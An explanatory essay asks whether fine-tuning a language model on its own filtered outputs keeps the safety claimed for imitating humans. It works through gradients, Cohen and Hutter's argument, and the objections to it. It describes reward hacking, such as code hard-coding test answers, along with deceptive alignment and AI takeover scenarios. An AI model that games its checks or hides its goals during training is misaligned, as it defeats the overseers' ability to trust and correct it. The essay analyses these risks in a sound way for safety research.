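# Is supervised imitation still safer than reinforcement learning when a model trains on its own outputs?

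## Imitation, reinforcement learning and training on a model's own outputs

Imitation learning trains a machine-learning model to reproduce the actions or text of a demonstrator, which can be a person, another model or an earlier version of the same model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model acts, a person or a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use both. They start with a model trained to predict text in a huge body of documents, then put it through further stages, called post-training, in which imitation and RL often alternate.

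Some AI safety researchers believe that a system trained to imitate humans is safer than one trained by reinforcement learning, because it behaves as humans do and stays near human ability. This reasoning depends on humans providing the demonstrations, but models now write many of them, and developers keep the ones that pass a test.

### What each kind of training changes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response *y* to a prompt *x* is the product of these steps:

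P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Software produces a response by drawing one token at a time from these probabilities. The same request for a Python function that returns the median of a list can therefore produce a correct program on one attempt and an incorrect one on another.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual form of imitation learning for language models, takes pairs of prompts x and target responses y and adjusts the model to minimize the average −log P(y | x). This raises the probability of the target text, token by token. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT as a close relative of behaviour cloning, an older method for copying an expert's actions. In both, a small mistake puts the model in a situation the expert never met, and errors compound. The formula also has no term for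 whether the median function works, so if the demonstrator's program has a bug, SFT makes the bug more likely too.

RL replaces the target text with a reward. The model samples its own responses, and training raises or lowers each response's log-probability in proportion to its "advantage", a number for how much better it did than expected. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company trained a reasoning model this way. For each question, the model writes 16 answers. If the answers are programs, a compiler and a set of test cases can score them. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 median functions pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing program gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing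 one about −0.58. This works without anyone supplying a correct median function, as long as the model sometimes writes one itself.

The data in that example are on-policy because they come from the current version of the model being trained. The same 16 programs would be off-policy if they were used a month later to train an updated version of the model. An outcome filter keeps an output only if its result passes a check. For example, a script could run each median function on five lists and delete every program that gets one wrong, without checking how the programs compute their answers.

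That blindness allows reward hacking, which is getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the task. For example, if the only test of a median function is the list [3, 1, 2], a program that simply returns 2 for that list passes without computing a median. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) taught models five such exploits, including hard-coded test cases, in order to study them. Developers also guard against exploits that models find on their own. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a technical report on an NVIDIA model, describes deleting later commits from the code repositories used in training and blocking downloads from GitHub, so that a coding agent could not earn its reward by looking up the reference fix.

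KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum of P(y) × log(P(y)/Q(y)) over all possible outputs y. Suppose a model indents half its programs with tabs and half with spaces before training, and uses spaces 90% of the time afterward. The divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be zero if nothing had changed. Many RL recipes subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward to keep the model close to a reference version of itself, but this penalty can be weak or absent. DeepSeek-AI set the multiplier at 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, and *GLM-5* (2026) removed the penalty from its reasoning RL to speed up improvement.

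### Four kinds of demonstration

The formula for supervised fine-tuning doesn't depend on who wrote the target text, so a listener learns little from the statement "we only did supervised fine-tuning." The demonstrations can come from at least four sources.

In the textbook case of imitation, people write the examples the model learns from. Current pipelines still use human-written examples, partly as a corrective. The GLM-5 developers added expert human responses to one of their later RL stages as anchors for style, after noticing that training on model-generated text alone tends to make the writing verbose and formulaic.

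A model can also write its own training examples, all of which are used without selection. This is often a poor way to raise ability. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) fine-tuned GLM-4.6 on 1,181 of its own recorded attempts at long tasks. The model's average benchmark score was 0.205 after training on unselected attempts and 0.421 after training on the same number of selected ones, which was higher than the original model's score. *Dockerless* (2026) reports a milder version of this result for coding agents. Training on all 16,000 available attempts brought no gain over the base model on any of three benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, training on a random 4,000 attempts gave a score of 58.2, compared with 60.6 for the 4,000 that an automatic verifier ranked highest.

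Those results explain why developers often prefer model-written demonstrations that have passed a check, such as a unit test, a comparison with the known answer to a maths problem or an evaluation by another model.

The last source is a larger system built from the model. Safety researchers call building such a system amplification, and their standard example is a human who answers a hard question by consulting many copies of the model. Small versions are already in use. Africa and Mani test one in which a model drafts an answer, receives the draft back with an instruction to improve it, and trains on the improved version. *AuXSpec* (2026) trains models to write formal specifications of programs, and it combines a failed first attempt, the feedback on it and the eventual repair into a single training example. The model learns to produce in one pass what earlier took several rounds with a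 checker.

Real datasets mix these sources. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the first training stage of DeepSeek-R1 used, among other data, reasoning text that an earlier RL-trained model had written and human annotators had filtered and corrected. It still helps to distinguish the sources, because the safety question has a different answer for each. For human-written demonstrations, the answer depends on what people do and how faithfully the model copies them. For unselected model output, it depends mostly on what the source model was already like, although Africa and Mani found that even training on unselected output can change a model's behavior. If the output is filtered by outcome, the answer also depends on what the filter lets through. If the source is a larger system, someone has to establish that the whole behaves as well as its parts, which is far from guaranteed.

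### One round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning

The standard procedure for training on selected outputs is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. One round goes like this:

1. The developer gathers prompts whose answers a program or a judge can check, such as "write a function that returns the median of a list", with a set of tests.
2. The model writes several responses to each prompt.
3. An outcome filter discards the responses that fail.
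4. Further rules thin out the survivors, so that easy prompts do not swamp the dataset and ugly successes drop out.
5. The developer runs ordinary SFT on what remains.

Deciding which of a model's attempts to train on takes a good deal of judgement. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains models to answer weather questions by writing and running code, has unusually explicit rules. An attempt qualifies only if the verifier gives it full credit, the server has logged a call to the tool that the question requires, and the final answer is in valid form. Attempts in which the model fixes an error in its own code still qualify. The developers then keep at most two attempts per question, preferring fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. Questions that the model never gets right therefore add nothing to the training set. The 4-billion-parameter model produced 1,801 full-credit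 attempts with the required tool call, or 31.7% of its total, compared with 55.0% for the 27-billion-parameter model.

RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, come close to having a model learn only from itself. They prompted a small model to solve school maths problems using up to 64 strategies, and sampled 128 candidate solutions from it for each problem and strategy. From the candidates with correct answers, they kept the one that a separate scoring model judged most faithful to the strategy. They then fine-tuned the same model on the solutions they had kept.

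Self-generated data often comes from a later version of the model than the one being trained on it. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a model that reasons about images and robot actions. Its developers first trained a model by RL and used it to write the examples. They then fine-tuned the clean pre-trained checkpoint, because continuing from the RL model would have carried over its narrow range of outputs. DeepSeek-AI did the same. Such an SFT stage is formally imitation, but much of the behaviour it imitates was learned through RL.

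Expert iteration repeats the round: the improved model writes the next batch of candidates, or a search procedure improves on the model's attempts, and the model trains again on the better outputs. The number of repetitions is not fixed, and the Hy-Embodied developers stopped after one cycle, which they found sufficient. In *AuXSpec*, 6,652 of the 19,492 SFT examples came from expert iteration, including 2,800 that the pipeline rewrote, and the rest came from a separate synthesis pipeline.

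In distillation, a model imitates demonstrations from another model or a larger system. Developers may or may not filter these demonstrations. In *Marathoner* (2026), a large model called Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks under three software set-ups. The developers then fine-tuned a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on only the 40,820 successful attempts, which were roughly a quarter of the total if Kimi K3 attempted each task once per set-up.

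In on-policy distillation, a newer variant, the student writes the text instead of the teacher. The teacher assigns its own probabilities to each token, and training reduces the KL divergence between the student's probabilities and the teacher's. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using this method to merge more than ten specialist models into one, and *GLM-5* and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describe a similar stage. No outcome filter selects the student's examples, but most of the teachers were themselves trained with RL.

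### How common this is

Training models on their own outputs is very common, at least among developers who publish their methods. Africa and Mani say that the post-training of Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 used repeated rejection sampling or best-of-n selection, in which a developer draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats DeepSeek-R1 as the clearest documented recipe for a reasoning model and names later models from Alibaba and Xiaomi that follow it.

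The recipe has four main stages: a first SFT on a small set of reasoning examples, a long run of RL, a second SFT and a final run of RL. For the second SFT, the researchers used rejection sampling, drawing several responses per prompt from the RL-trained checkpoint and keeping only the correct ones. They checked correctness with fixed rules where possible, and otherwise used the company's earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare the response with a reference answer. They also removed reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which they added about 200,000 others on topics such as writing and factual questions, many of them reused from DeepSeek-V3's training. The final dataset has 804,745 examples, including 395,285 on mathematics and 211,129 on code. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveys later work in which other groups built datasets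 from DeepSeek-R1's validated reasoning and trained smaller models on them.

The datasets in 2026 are larger. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* drew four candidates per query and kept about a million examples after filtering for correct answers, sound reasoning as judged by a critic model, and agreement among the candidates. For competitive programming alone, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* lists 1.2 million solutions in Python, 1.0 million in C++ and 1.3 million that use Python as a tool, all from rejection sampling on the output of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. In NVIDIA's data on software issues, many attempts that completed the task still contained habits the engineers did not want to teach, so they added filters for forbidden version-control commands, untested edits and leftover debugging code.

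A developer can truthfully describe a training stage as supervised imitation even when the student copies a model trained with reinforcement learning (RL), and copies only the outputs that passed a test of success. Several researchers regard this selection as itself a form of RL. The argument for imitation's safety assumed a human demonstrator, whose conduct and abilities the student would share, and it is not obvious how much of that argument still applies when a filter on model outputs replaces the human. Is supervised imitation still safer than RL when a model trains on its own outputs, and if so, which part of the procedure makes it safer?

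## The argument that imitating humans is safe

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter give the fullest defence of imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025). They claim only that a very advanced system trained by supervised learning to imitate humans would very likely not take control of humanity and then cause or permit its extinction. Such a system could still lie, write bad code or help a criminal, since people do all of these things.

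The argument has four premises:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who did gain it would accept human extinction.
3. A system that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one.
4. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well.

An advanced imitator will therefore probably not do this. Cohen and Hutter think the burden of proof is on anyone who disagrees, because training an imitator means optimizing hard for being indistinguishable from a human, which is a safe target. They contrast imitators with RL agents that plan over long periods, which are trained to be competent and get no credit for resembling people. They want regulators to restrict those agents without burdening imitators.

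Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has argued that an imitator won't deliberately do anything its demonstrator wouldn't do, whereas RL from human ratings may find very creative and sometimes harmful ways to get reward. This argument applies to everyday misconduct as well as extinction. If working programmers never write a median function that hard-codes the answer 2 for the list [3, 1, 2], a model that copies them has no reason to write one, even when that list is the only test. A model trained with RL does have a reason, because the hard-coded function gets as much reward as an honest solution. An imitator still makes mistakes, but not in pursuit of a goal.

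Premise 4 needs more care than it seems to, because supervised fine-tuning minimizes an average loss, and rare events barely affect an average. Suppose a model matches its demonstrators perfectly, except that at each step it has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something no person would do. Its average loss rises by about a millionth, which no developer would notice. Over a million steps, though, the model has a 63% chance of doing something inhuman at least once. Safety from imitation therefore requires a guarantee about rare events in particular.

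### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves such a guarantee for an idealized imitator that has to learn in a world that never resets. Earlier proofs about imitation assumed that the world restarts after each attempt, as when a driving program gets a new car after every crash.

It begins with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator and gives each one a prior weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step it considers only the top models. A model qualifies if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it, where α is a small number the designer chooses. The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any top model gives it:

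P(imitator itself takes action a) = minimum over top models π of π(a | history)

These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, θ, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose. Suppose one top model of a programmer gives tabs and spaces a probability of 0.5 each, while another gives tabs 0.1 and spaces 0.9. The imitator then uses tabs with probability 0.1 and spaces with probability 0.5, and asks with the remaining 0.4.

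As long as the true model of the demonstrator is among the top models, the imitator never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Asking adds θ times the demonstrator's own probability. So at every step:

P(a under the imitator) ≤ (1 + θ) × P(a under the demonstrator)

If the 10% model is the true one, tabs come up with probability 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.14, which is exactly this limit. Over many steps the factors multiply, so the proof works only if θ shrinks. Cohen and colleagues show that it does by proving that the expected sum of θ³ over all the imitator's steps is at most s = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12), where |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the prior weight on the true model.

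The main theorem concerns a bad event B within the first t steps. Let p be the probability of B if the demonstrator had acted the whole time, let E be the event that the true model always stays among the top models, and let R = t²s/p. Then:

P(B and E under the imitator) ≤ t²s / [log(R/27) − 3 log log(1 + R^(1/3)/3)]³

If an event is unlikely under the demonstrator, the bound limits how likely it can be under the imitator. As p falls to zero, so does the bound, but slowly, because it depends on p only through log p. E holds with probability at least 1 − α/w, so the total probability of B can exceed the bound by at most α/w.

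The bound is far too loose for a developer to use as a safety margin. With two possible actions, 1,000 steps, α = 0.001 and a generous prior weight of 0.1 on the truth, the formula gives a number below 1 only if the demonstrator's probability of the bad event is under about 10^−346,000. The theorem does establish that the imitator's risk goes to zero along with the demonstrator's, up to the α/w term, even in a world where mistakes can't be undone.

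The method does far better than its bound in the one small test that Cohen and colleagues report. They simulated a travel agent who picks restaurant features for three clients, each of whom quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million candidate models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps it asked for help about 487 times on average, which is roughly 4% of the requests, and in 20 runs no client quit.

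The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The list of candidate models must be finite or countable and must contain the true demonstrator exactly, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. The designer must set α well below w without knowing w. The world and the demonstrator must respond to an action the same way whether the demonstrator or the imitator chose it. The demonstrator must also remain available to answer questions indefinitely, though the questions become less frequent.

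Ordinary SFT meets almost none of these conditions. It doesn't take the minimum over rival models of the demonstrator, and the resulting model can't defer to a person when it is uncertain about a token. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues found in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025) that a KL penalty tying an RL agent to a Bayesian imitator is not a reliable substitute. The theorem also doesn't specify who the demonstrator is, so if the demonstrator is a model that cheats on one task in twenty, an imitator that cheats equally often satisfies the theorem.

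### Human conduct and human ability

No human has taken control of humanity, and inability must explain a good part of this, since plenty of people have tried to rule as much of the world as they could reach. Whether people were unwilling or unable matters because the argument can support two different conclusions. One is that an imitator will have human-like conduct, using whatever abilities it has as people would. The other is that it will have near-human ability, so it can't do much that people can't.

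Premise 1 mostly supports near-human ability, while premise 2 supports human-like conduct in only one respect. It is plausible that very few people would let everyone die, since that includes their own families, but much less plausible that very few would grab enormous wealth or power if they could keep it. If an imitator stays near human ability, such greed hardly matters for extinction, because ordinary people can't conquer the world. If it becomes far more able than any human, safety depends entirely on human-like conduct, and there is no data on how people would use powers that no person has ever had.

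The main objections to the argument challenge different conclusions. Krueger's is about how a model trained to imitate humans behaves, Yudkowsky's is mostly about what it is able to do, and the objection from deceptive alignment is about whether good imitation in training is evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

### Krueger: unlimited planning may be the simpler hypothesis

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, AI researcher David Krueger (2019) worries that a learner that favours simple explanations could model people inaccurately in a dangerous way. He argues that human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model that imitates them should end up with something like a planning process of its own, though probably not exactly the right one. For example, a person plans over a limited period, but the model might learn to plan without that limit. An unlimited planner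 tends to have instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, because they help with almost any other goal. "Achieve X" is also a shorter description than "achieve X the way a person would", which requires a lot of detail about people, so a learner that favours simplicity may settle on the shorter one.

Krueger was quite unsure how much this matters. He acknowledged that small errors in the imitation may be harmless, and that developers might be able to prevent solutions that resemble planning by restricting the kinds of model they train.

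Cohen and Hutter reply that the data would quickly rule out the dangerous hypothesis. On their reading, optimal planning in Krueger's sense includes taking over the world just to be sure of success, and no human has ever behaved like that. Even very thorough human effort, such as agonizing for hours over the wording of a paper, looks nothing like it. A simpler hypothesis starts out more probable, but evidence can quickly outweigh that advantage. Suppose the learner initially considers the optimal-planner hypothesis 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) times more likely than the human hypothesis. If the planner hypothesis gives each observed action half the probability that the human hypothesis gives it, the two become equally likely after 50 observations.

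They also consider the possibility that people act optimally in a few special contexts and the learner concludes that it should do whatever is optimal there. But the learner has to explain the whole dataset, and "people act like people, except in contexts A, B and C, where they act optimally for goals X, Y and Z" is a more cumbersome explanation than "people act like people". They expect an advanced algorithm to find a better explanation if it is only a small edit away.

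This is a good answer to the idea that an imitator of humans would learn to conquer the world, but it is weaker against a milder version of the objection. A planner that looks somewhat further ahead than people do, or has somewhat more ambitious goals, would behave almost identically on most of the training data, so each observation would be only weak evidence against it. A neural network also doesn't weigh every hypothesis from the start, as an ideal Bayesian does. It could learn general planning before it learns the human limits on planning, and it would be risky to use before it had learned those limits.

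### Yudkowsky: predicting people can take more than human ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, questions the idea that imitation keeps a system near human ability. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he argues that predicting all the text on the internet is harder than being the smartest person who wrote any of it. Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list of products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. Anyone can write the line "10403 = 101 × 103" by picking two primes and multiplying them. A model that reads the line from left to right sees 10403 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. If the primes have a few hundred digits each, nobody knows how to do that on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

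The example works because the writer knew something that the predictor doesn't, which is true of much other text. A lab report gives the result of an experiment that the author watched, and a predictor that hasn't seen the experiment has to infer the result. The point about the task's difficulty is sound, but a task with no upper limit on skill doesn't guarantee that any actual model will exceed the human level at it.

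Cohen and Hutter answer two related arguments by Yudkowsky. The older one, from 2008, is that very good prediction requires choices about what to pay attention to. Some part of the system would make those choices to improve accuracy, and it would realize that controlling humanity and its computers would help. Cohen and Hutter respond that this part would have no reason to model itself as acting on the world, because in all its experience its choices have affected only the computation around it. A model that covers only that computation explains everything the part has observed, and it is simpler than a model that also includes a physical computer on Earth and how each possible choice would change that computer.

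Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that if a system can simulate a human working out how to reach a goal, it contains the ability to work out how to reach goals. Cohen and Hutter accept this but deny that it is dangerous. A planning routine takes in a goal, a set of available actions and a model of what those actions do, and produces a plan. A plan to manufacture computers by sending certain emails produces no computers until something sends the emails. An imitator runs the routine to predict what a person would do next, and the plan can affect the outside world only through that prediction. They add that predicting people requires only the kind of planning humans do, which is fairly good and a bit lazy.

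These replies support the claim that an imitator acts like a human by separating what a system could work out from what it does. They do little to show that its ability stays near the human level. In the case of the prime numbers, superhuman ability shows up in the output, since the accurate continuation of "10403 =" is the pair of factors. Whether trained systems actually exceed their demonstrators is partly an empirical matter, but Yudkowsky's example shows that premise 4 doesn't guarantee near-human ability, because imitating human text very well can require doing things that the people who wrote it could not do in the same position.

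### Deceptive alignment

A model is deceptively aligned if it behaves well in training to keep training from changing a goal of its own. Evan Hubinger and colleagues set out the idea in 2019. When the argument is applied to imitation, it involves two neural networks that fit the training data equally well. One computes what a person would do and outputs that. The other contains a goal-directed component that represents itself as being in training, outputs accurate imitations for now, and will act differently after deployment. Because both fit equally well, the data alone can't rule out the deceptive network.

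Cohen and Hutter point out that the examples in the 2019 paper concern RL agents, and they doubt that the argument carries over to imitation. The component would need to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its outputs affect how training changes it, and that it will later be deployed. None of these beliefs helps it predict a person's next action, which doesn't require it to believe that anything exists after the current computation ends.

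Cohen and Hutter also argue that the deceptive component couldn't protect itself from being trained away. Some part of the network has to compute what a person would do, and during training the deceptive component's only useful job is to approve the result. A constant "yes" would do that job just as well, so training will tend to replace the component with the constant and put its parameters to better use. The component can't steer this process, because it can only choose whether to approve the imitation, and that one choice can't cancel an update to a huge number of parameters. They don't consider this argument conclusive. It gets more complicated if the deceiving and imitating parts share parameters, as they could in some architectures.

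The point about parameters seems stronger than the point about beliefs, at least for language models, whose training data include a great deal of writing about how people train and deploy language models. But both points are weaker when a model writes its own training data. A coding agent's recorded attempts contain its commands and the file changes that followed, so the data now show the network's outputs affecting something outside the network. And if a deceptive component influenced what the model wrote, SFT on that text trains the model to reproduce that influence along with everything else. If a model trains on unselected samples from its own unmodified probabilities, the SFT update averages to zero at the start, so on average it doesn't remove the component, although chance variation in a finite sample can still move the model. This removes one of the better reasons to expect training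 to get rid of a deceptive component, though it doesn't show that one would arise.

### Which premises need a human demonstrator

Substituting a model for the human leaves some parts of the argument untouched and removes the evidence for others.

| Part of the argument | Does it need a human demonstrator? | When a model writes the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No demonstrator has taken total control | Yes, for its evidence | True so far, but the record covers a few years instead of all of history |
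| 2. Very few demonstrators would accept extinction | Yes | Someone has to establish this separately for the model |
| 3. A takeover would be a poor, easily recognized imitation | Yes | Depends on what the model does, which people know less well than what people do |
| 4. An advanced imitator imitates well | No | Holds equally, and applies to the model's faults too |
| Christiano's shorter reason | No | Holds, but the source model may already do creative and harmful things for reward |
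| The 2022 theorem | No | Holds under the same assumptions, and keeps rare only what was rare in the source model |

The argument that imitation is safe depends on the source being human, although its claims about how well an imitator copies apply to any source. A model that imitates another model extremely well can still be dangerous if the model it copies is dangerous.

The argument also relies on human limits in a less obvious way. One of the six arguments that Cohen and Hutter rebut comes from a story by the writer Gwern Branwen, in which a language model comes to treat its own output as the story of a superintelligent AI and continues it through to the AI's takeover. They answer that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of that author would describe a strategy that works in the story, which is very different from one that works in reality. This is convincing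 for human authors, but it would not cover stories written by a model that was much better at planning than people are.

By contrast, their answer to the strangest of the six doesn't depend on human abilities, so it would also hold if the data came from a machine. Christiano suggested in 2016 that an ideal predictor might take seriously the hypothesis that intelligent beings in another universe are sending its data and inserting a few well-timed errors to serve their own ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that these beings would first have to choose an important world to copy, so it is simpler to suppose that the data come directly from such a world.

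### A dataset of successes

Cohen and Hutter acknowledge an exception to their reply to Krueger. If every action in the dataset happened to be optimally planned, the learner would have no ordinary human behaviour to contrast with optimal planning, and "whoever produced this acts optimally" would no longer be a cumbersome explanation. Cohen and Hutter set this case aside because humans generally can't recognize which actions are optimally planned, so it is unclear how anyone could assemble such a dataset.

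An outcome filter needs only a test for success, not a test for good planning, and developers already use such filters to assemble datasets of millions of successful actions. Filtering changes what a learner can infer from the data. Suppose a model writes functions to compute a median, and a quarter of them pass their tests. In the complete record, a single failure refutes the hypothesis that the writer always passes, but the filter deletes the failures. If 20 programs remain and the learner treats them as an ordinary sample, it should favour "always passes" over "passes a quarter of the time" by 4²⁰ to 1, or about a trillion to one. Failures in a dataset of human actions are also part of the evidence that the learner is imitating a human, and an outcome filter removes them.

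An attempt can succeed without being close to optimally planned. Some successful attempts are lucky or clumsy, and NVIDIA's engineers found untested edits and leftover debugging code in attempts that had completed the task. Cohen and Hutter are also right, against Krueger, that a filter can keep only what the source model produced. If none of that model's median functions came with an attempt to seize extra computers, the filtered data are still strong evidence that they did not come from an unlimited planner. For short, self-contained tasks, the filter therefore adds little reason to fear a takeover.

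Filtering gives more support to a simpler hypothesis, that the writer does whatever passes the check. Unfiltered human work is evidence against this hypothesis, since people often do a task honestly and fail, but every example in a filtered dataset is consistent with it. If the check is accurate, "do whatever passes" and "do the task" lead to the same outputs, so the data can't be used to distinguish them. If the check is flawed, the data may favour "do whatever passes". For example, suppose the task is to write a median function and the only test is the list [3, 1, 2]. The filter keeps honest median functions and also any program that just returns 2, and "do whatever passes" is the simplest explanation of a dataset that contains both.

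The length of the task matters too. The best way to pass a test of a median function is nearly always to write a correct median function. But if the task is to run a simulated company for a year, and the filter keeps the most profitable tenth of the attempts, it would select for gathering resources and outmanoeuvring rivals, because both are part of doing well. People could build the dataset without having to recognize a good plan.

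## When imitating selected outputs amounts to reinforcement learning

The same test can serve as an outcome filter or an RL reward. For example, a script might test a model's functions for computing a median on five lists. A developer can use the results to choose which functions go into an SFT dataset, or give the results to an RL algorithm as rewards of 1 and 0. When the model has only just written the functions, both methods change its weights in exactly the same direction. Later the directions differ, by an amount that depends mostly on how often the developer collects new outputs.

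### The gradient of selected imitation

Training follows a gradient, which gives the rate at which some quantity rises as each of the model's parameters increases. Let p be the probability that the model passes the test on a prompt x. It is the sum of P(y | x) over all passing responses y. Plain RL with a pass/fail reward is designed to raise p, so it follows the gradient of p, written ∇p.

Nobody can add up p directly, because there are far too many possible responses. REINFORCE, an RL algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates ∇p from samples instead. It uses a rule from calculus: the gradient of log P equals the gradient of P divided by P. This gives:

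∇p = sum over passing y of P(y | x) × ∇log P(y | x)

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own responses, in which a passing response counts as ∇log P(y | x) and a failing one counts as zero. But ∇log P(y | x) is also the step that SFT takes when y is the target text. Only the frequencies differ. Once the filter has removed the failures, a passing response y makes up a share P(y | x)/p of what is left, so the average SFT step is:

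sum over passing y of [P(y | x)/p] × ∇log P(y | x) = ∇p/p = ∇log p

SFT on a model's own passing outputs therefore follows the policy gradient divided by the success rate, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the success rate. Davis and Recht (2025) prove this in a few lines in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains the same theorem and turns it into an RL algorithm. This algorithm divides the sum of the passing samples' steps by the number of passing samples, whereas REINFORCE divides it by the number of all samples.

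The identity is exact only at the first step, when the model is still the one that generated the data. It also requires some responses to pass, and Davis and Recht point out that every version of the policy gradient has this requirement.

### A prompt with an honest solution and a cheat

Suppose a prompt asks for a median function and the tests are weak. In 30% of samples, the model writes an honest function that passes. In 2%, it writes a program that passes by gaming the tests, and in the other 68%, it writes a program that fails. The success rate p is therefore 0.32.

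For simplicity, we assume the model can produce only these three outputs. Each has a logit, a raw score that the model converts into a probability. Raising one output's logit makes that output more likely and the other two less likely. The policy gradient on a logit is the output's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average, so for the honest function it is 0.30 × (1 − 0.32) = 0.204. The SFT gradient is the output's share of the filtered data minus its current probability. The honest function makes up 0.30/0.32 = 93.75% of the passing outputs, so its SFT gradient is 0.9375 − 0.30 = 0.6375.

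| Output | Probability at the start | Policy gradient | SFT gradient | Probability after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, passes | 0.30 | 0.204 | 0.6375 | 0.9375 |
| Games the tests, passes | 0.02 | 0.0136 | 0.0425 | 0.0625 |
| Fails | 0.68 | −0.2176 | −0.68 | 0 |

Every SFT gradient is the policy gradient divided by 0.32, so with a single prompt a developer could turn one update into the other by changing the learning rate.

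Both updates raise the logit of the cheat because it passes the tests. If SFT continues until the model matches the filtered data, the model writes honest functions on 93.75% of attempts and games the tests on the other 6.25%. The ratio between them is still 15 to 1, but the model gamed the tests on only 2% of attempts before training.

### Hard prompts get more weight

With many prompts, dividing by p changes the prompts' relative weights as well as the step length, because each prompt has its own success rate. If the model passes one task half the time and another 1% of the time, dividing by p multiplies the first task's gradient by 2 and the second's by 100.

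A developer gets this weighting by training on the same number of passing outputs for each prompt, for example one. If the developer instead samples 16 outputs for every prompt and keeps all that pass, the easy task contributes about 8 examples and the hard one 0.16 on average. SFT then follows the plain policy gradient, without the division by p. *Zephyrus-R1* keeps at most two attempts per question, which shifts weight toward the questions its models found hard. It also prefers short attempts with few errors, which works like an extra term in the reward.

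Full weighting by 1/p would need unlimited sampling, because a prompt drops out if none of its attempts pass. If each prompt gets N attempts and we keep one passing attempt whenever there is one, the weight on ∇p is (1 − (1 − p)^N)/p, which is at most N. GRPO, the RL algorithm that DeepSeek-AI used for DeepSeek-R1, divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The table compares the two methods.

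| Success rate | REINFORCE | GRPO (idealized) | SFT, one pass from 16 attempts | SFT, one pass, unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

On this measure, filtered SFT with 16 attempts is closer to GRPO than REINFORCE is, at least for the hard prompts that developers care most about. So it would be odd to count REINFORCE and GRPO as RL but exclude filtered SFT because of its weights.

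Researchers disagree about whether the logarithm of the success rate p is a better target than p itself. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* treats the logarithm as the principled target, because supervised learning also maximizes a log-probability, and regards standard RL as a first-order approximation to it. Its algorithm beat GRPO in all the settings tested, and on maths problems it made sampling several answers per problem up to 20 times as efficient. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the logarithm. They note that maximizing any increasing function of p is equivalent for a single prompt, and that a flexible enough model would reach the same optimum under all such functions, with all of its probability on passing answers. The choice probably affects how fast a model learns, but it doesn't separate honest passes from cheats, because both count equally toward p.

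### Qin and Springenberg's lower bound

The identity covers only the first step, but an SFT run may take thousands of steps on the same data. *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) gives a result that covers the whole run, showing that SFT on filtered data maximizes a lower bound on the RL objective.

Call the demonstrator that produced the data the reference. The success rate of the model in training is an average over the reference's outputs, as long as the average corrects for how much more or less likely the new model makes each one:

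p(new) = average over reference outputs of R(y) × P_new(y)/P_ref(y)

Here R(y) is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. For any positive number r, r ≥ 1 + log r, and the two sides are equal only when r = 1. Applying this to the ratio of probabilities gives:

p(new) ≥ average over reference outputs of R(y) × [1 + log(P_new(y)/P_ref(y))]

Training can change only one part of the right-hand side, the average of R(y) × log P_new(y). Up to a constant factor, this average is the SFT objective on the passing outputs, so improving that objective also raises a lower bound on the success rate. The proof assumes that the new model never produces an output that the reference could not have produced.

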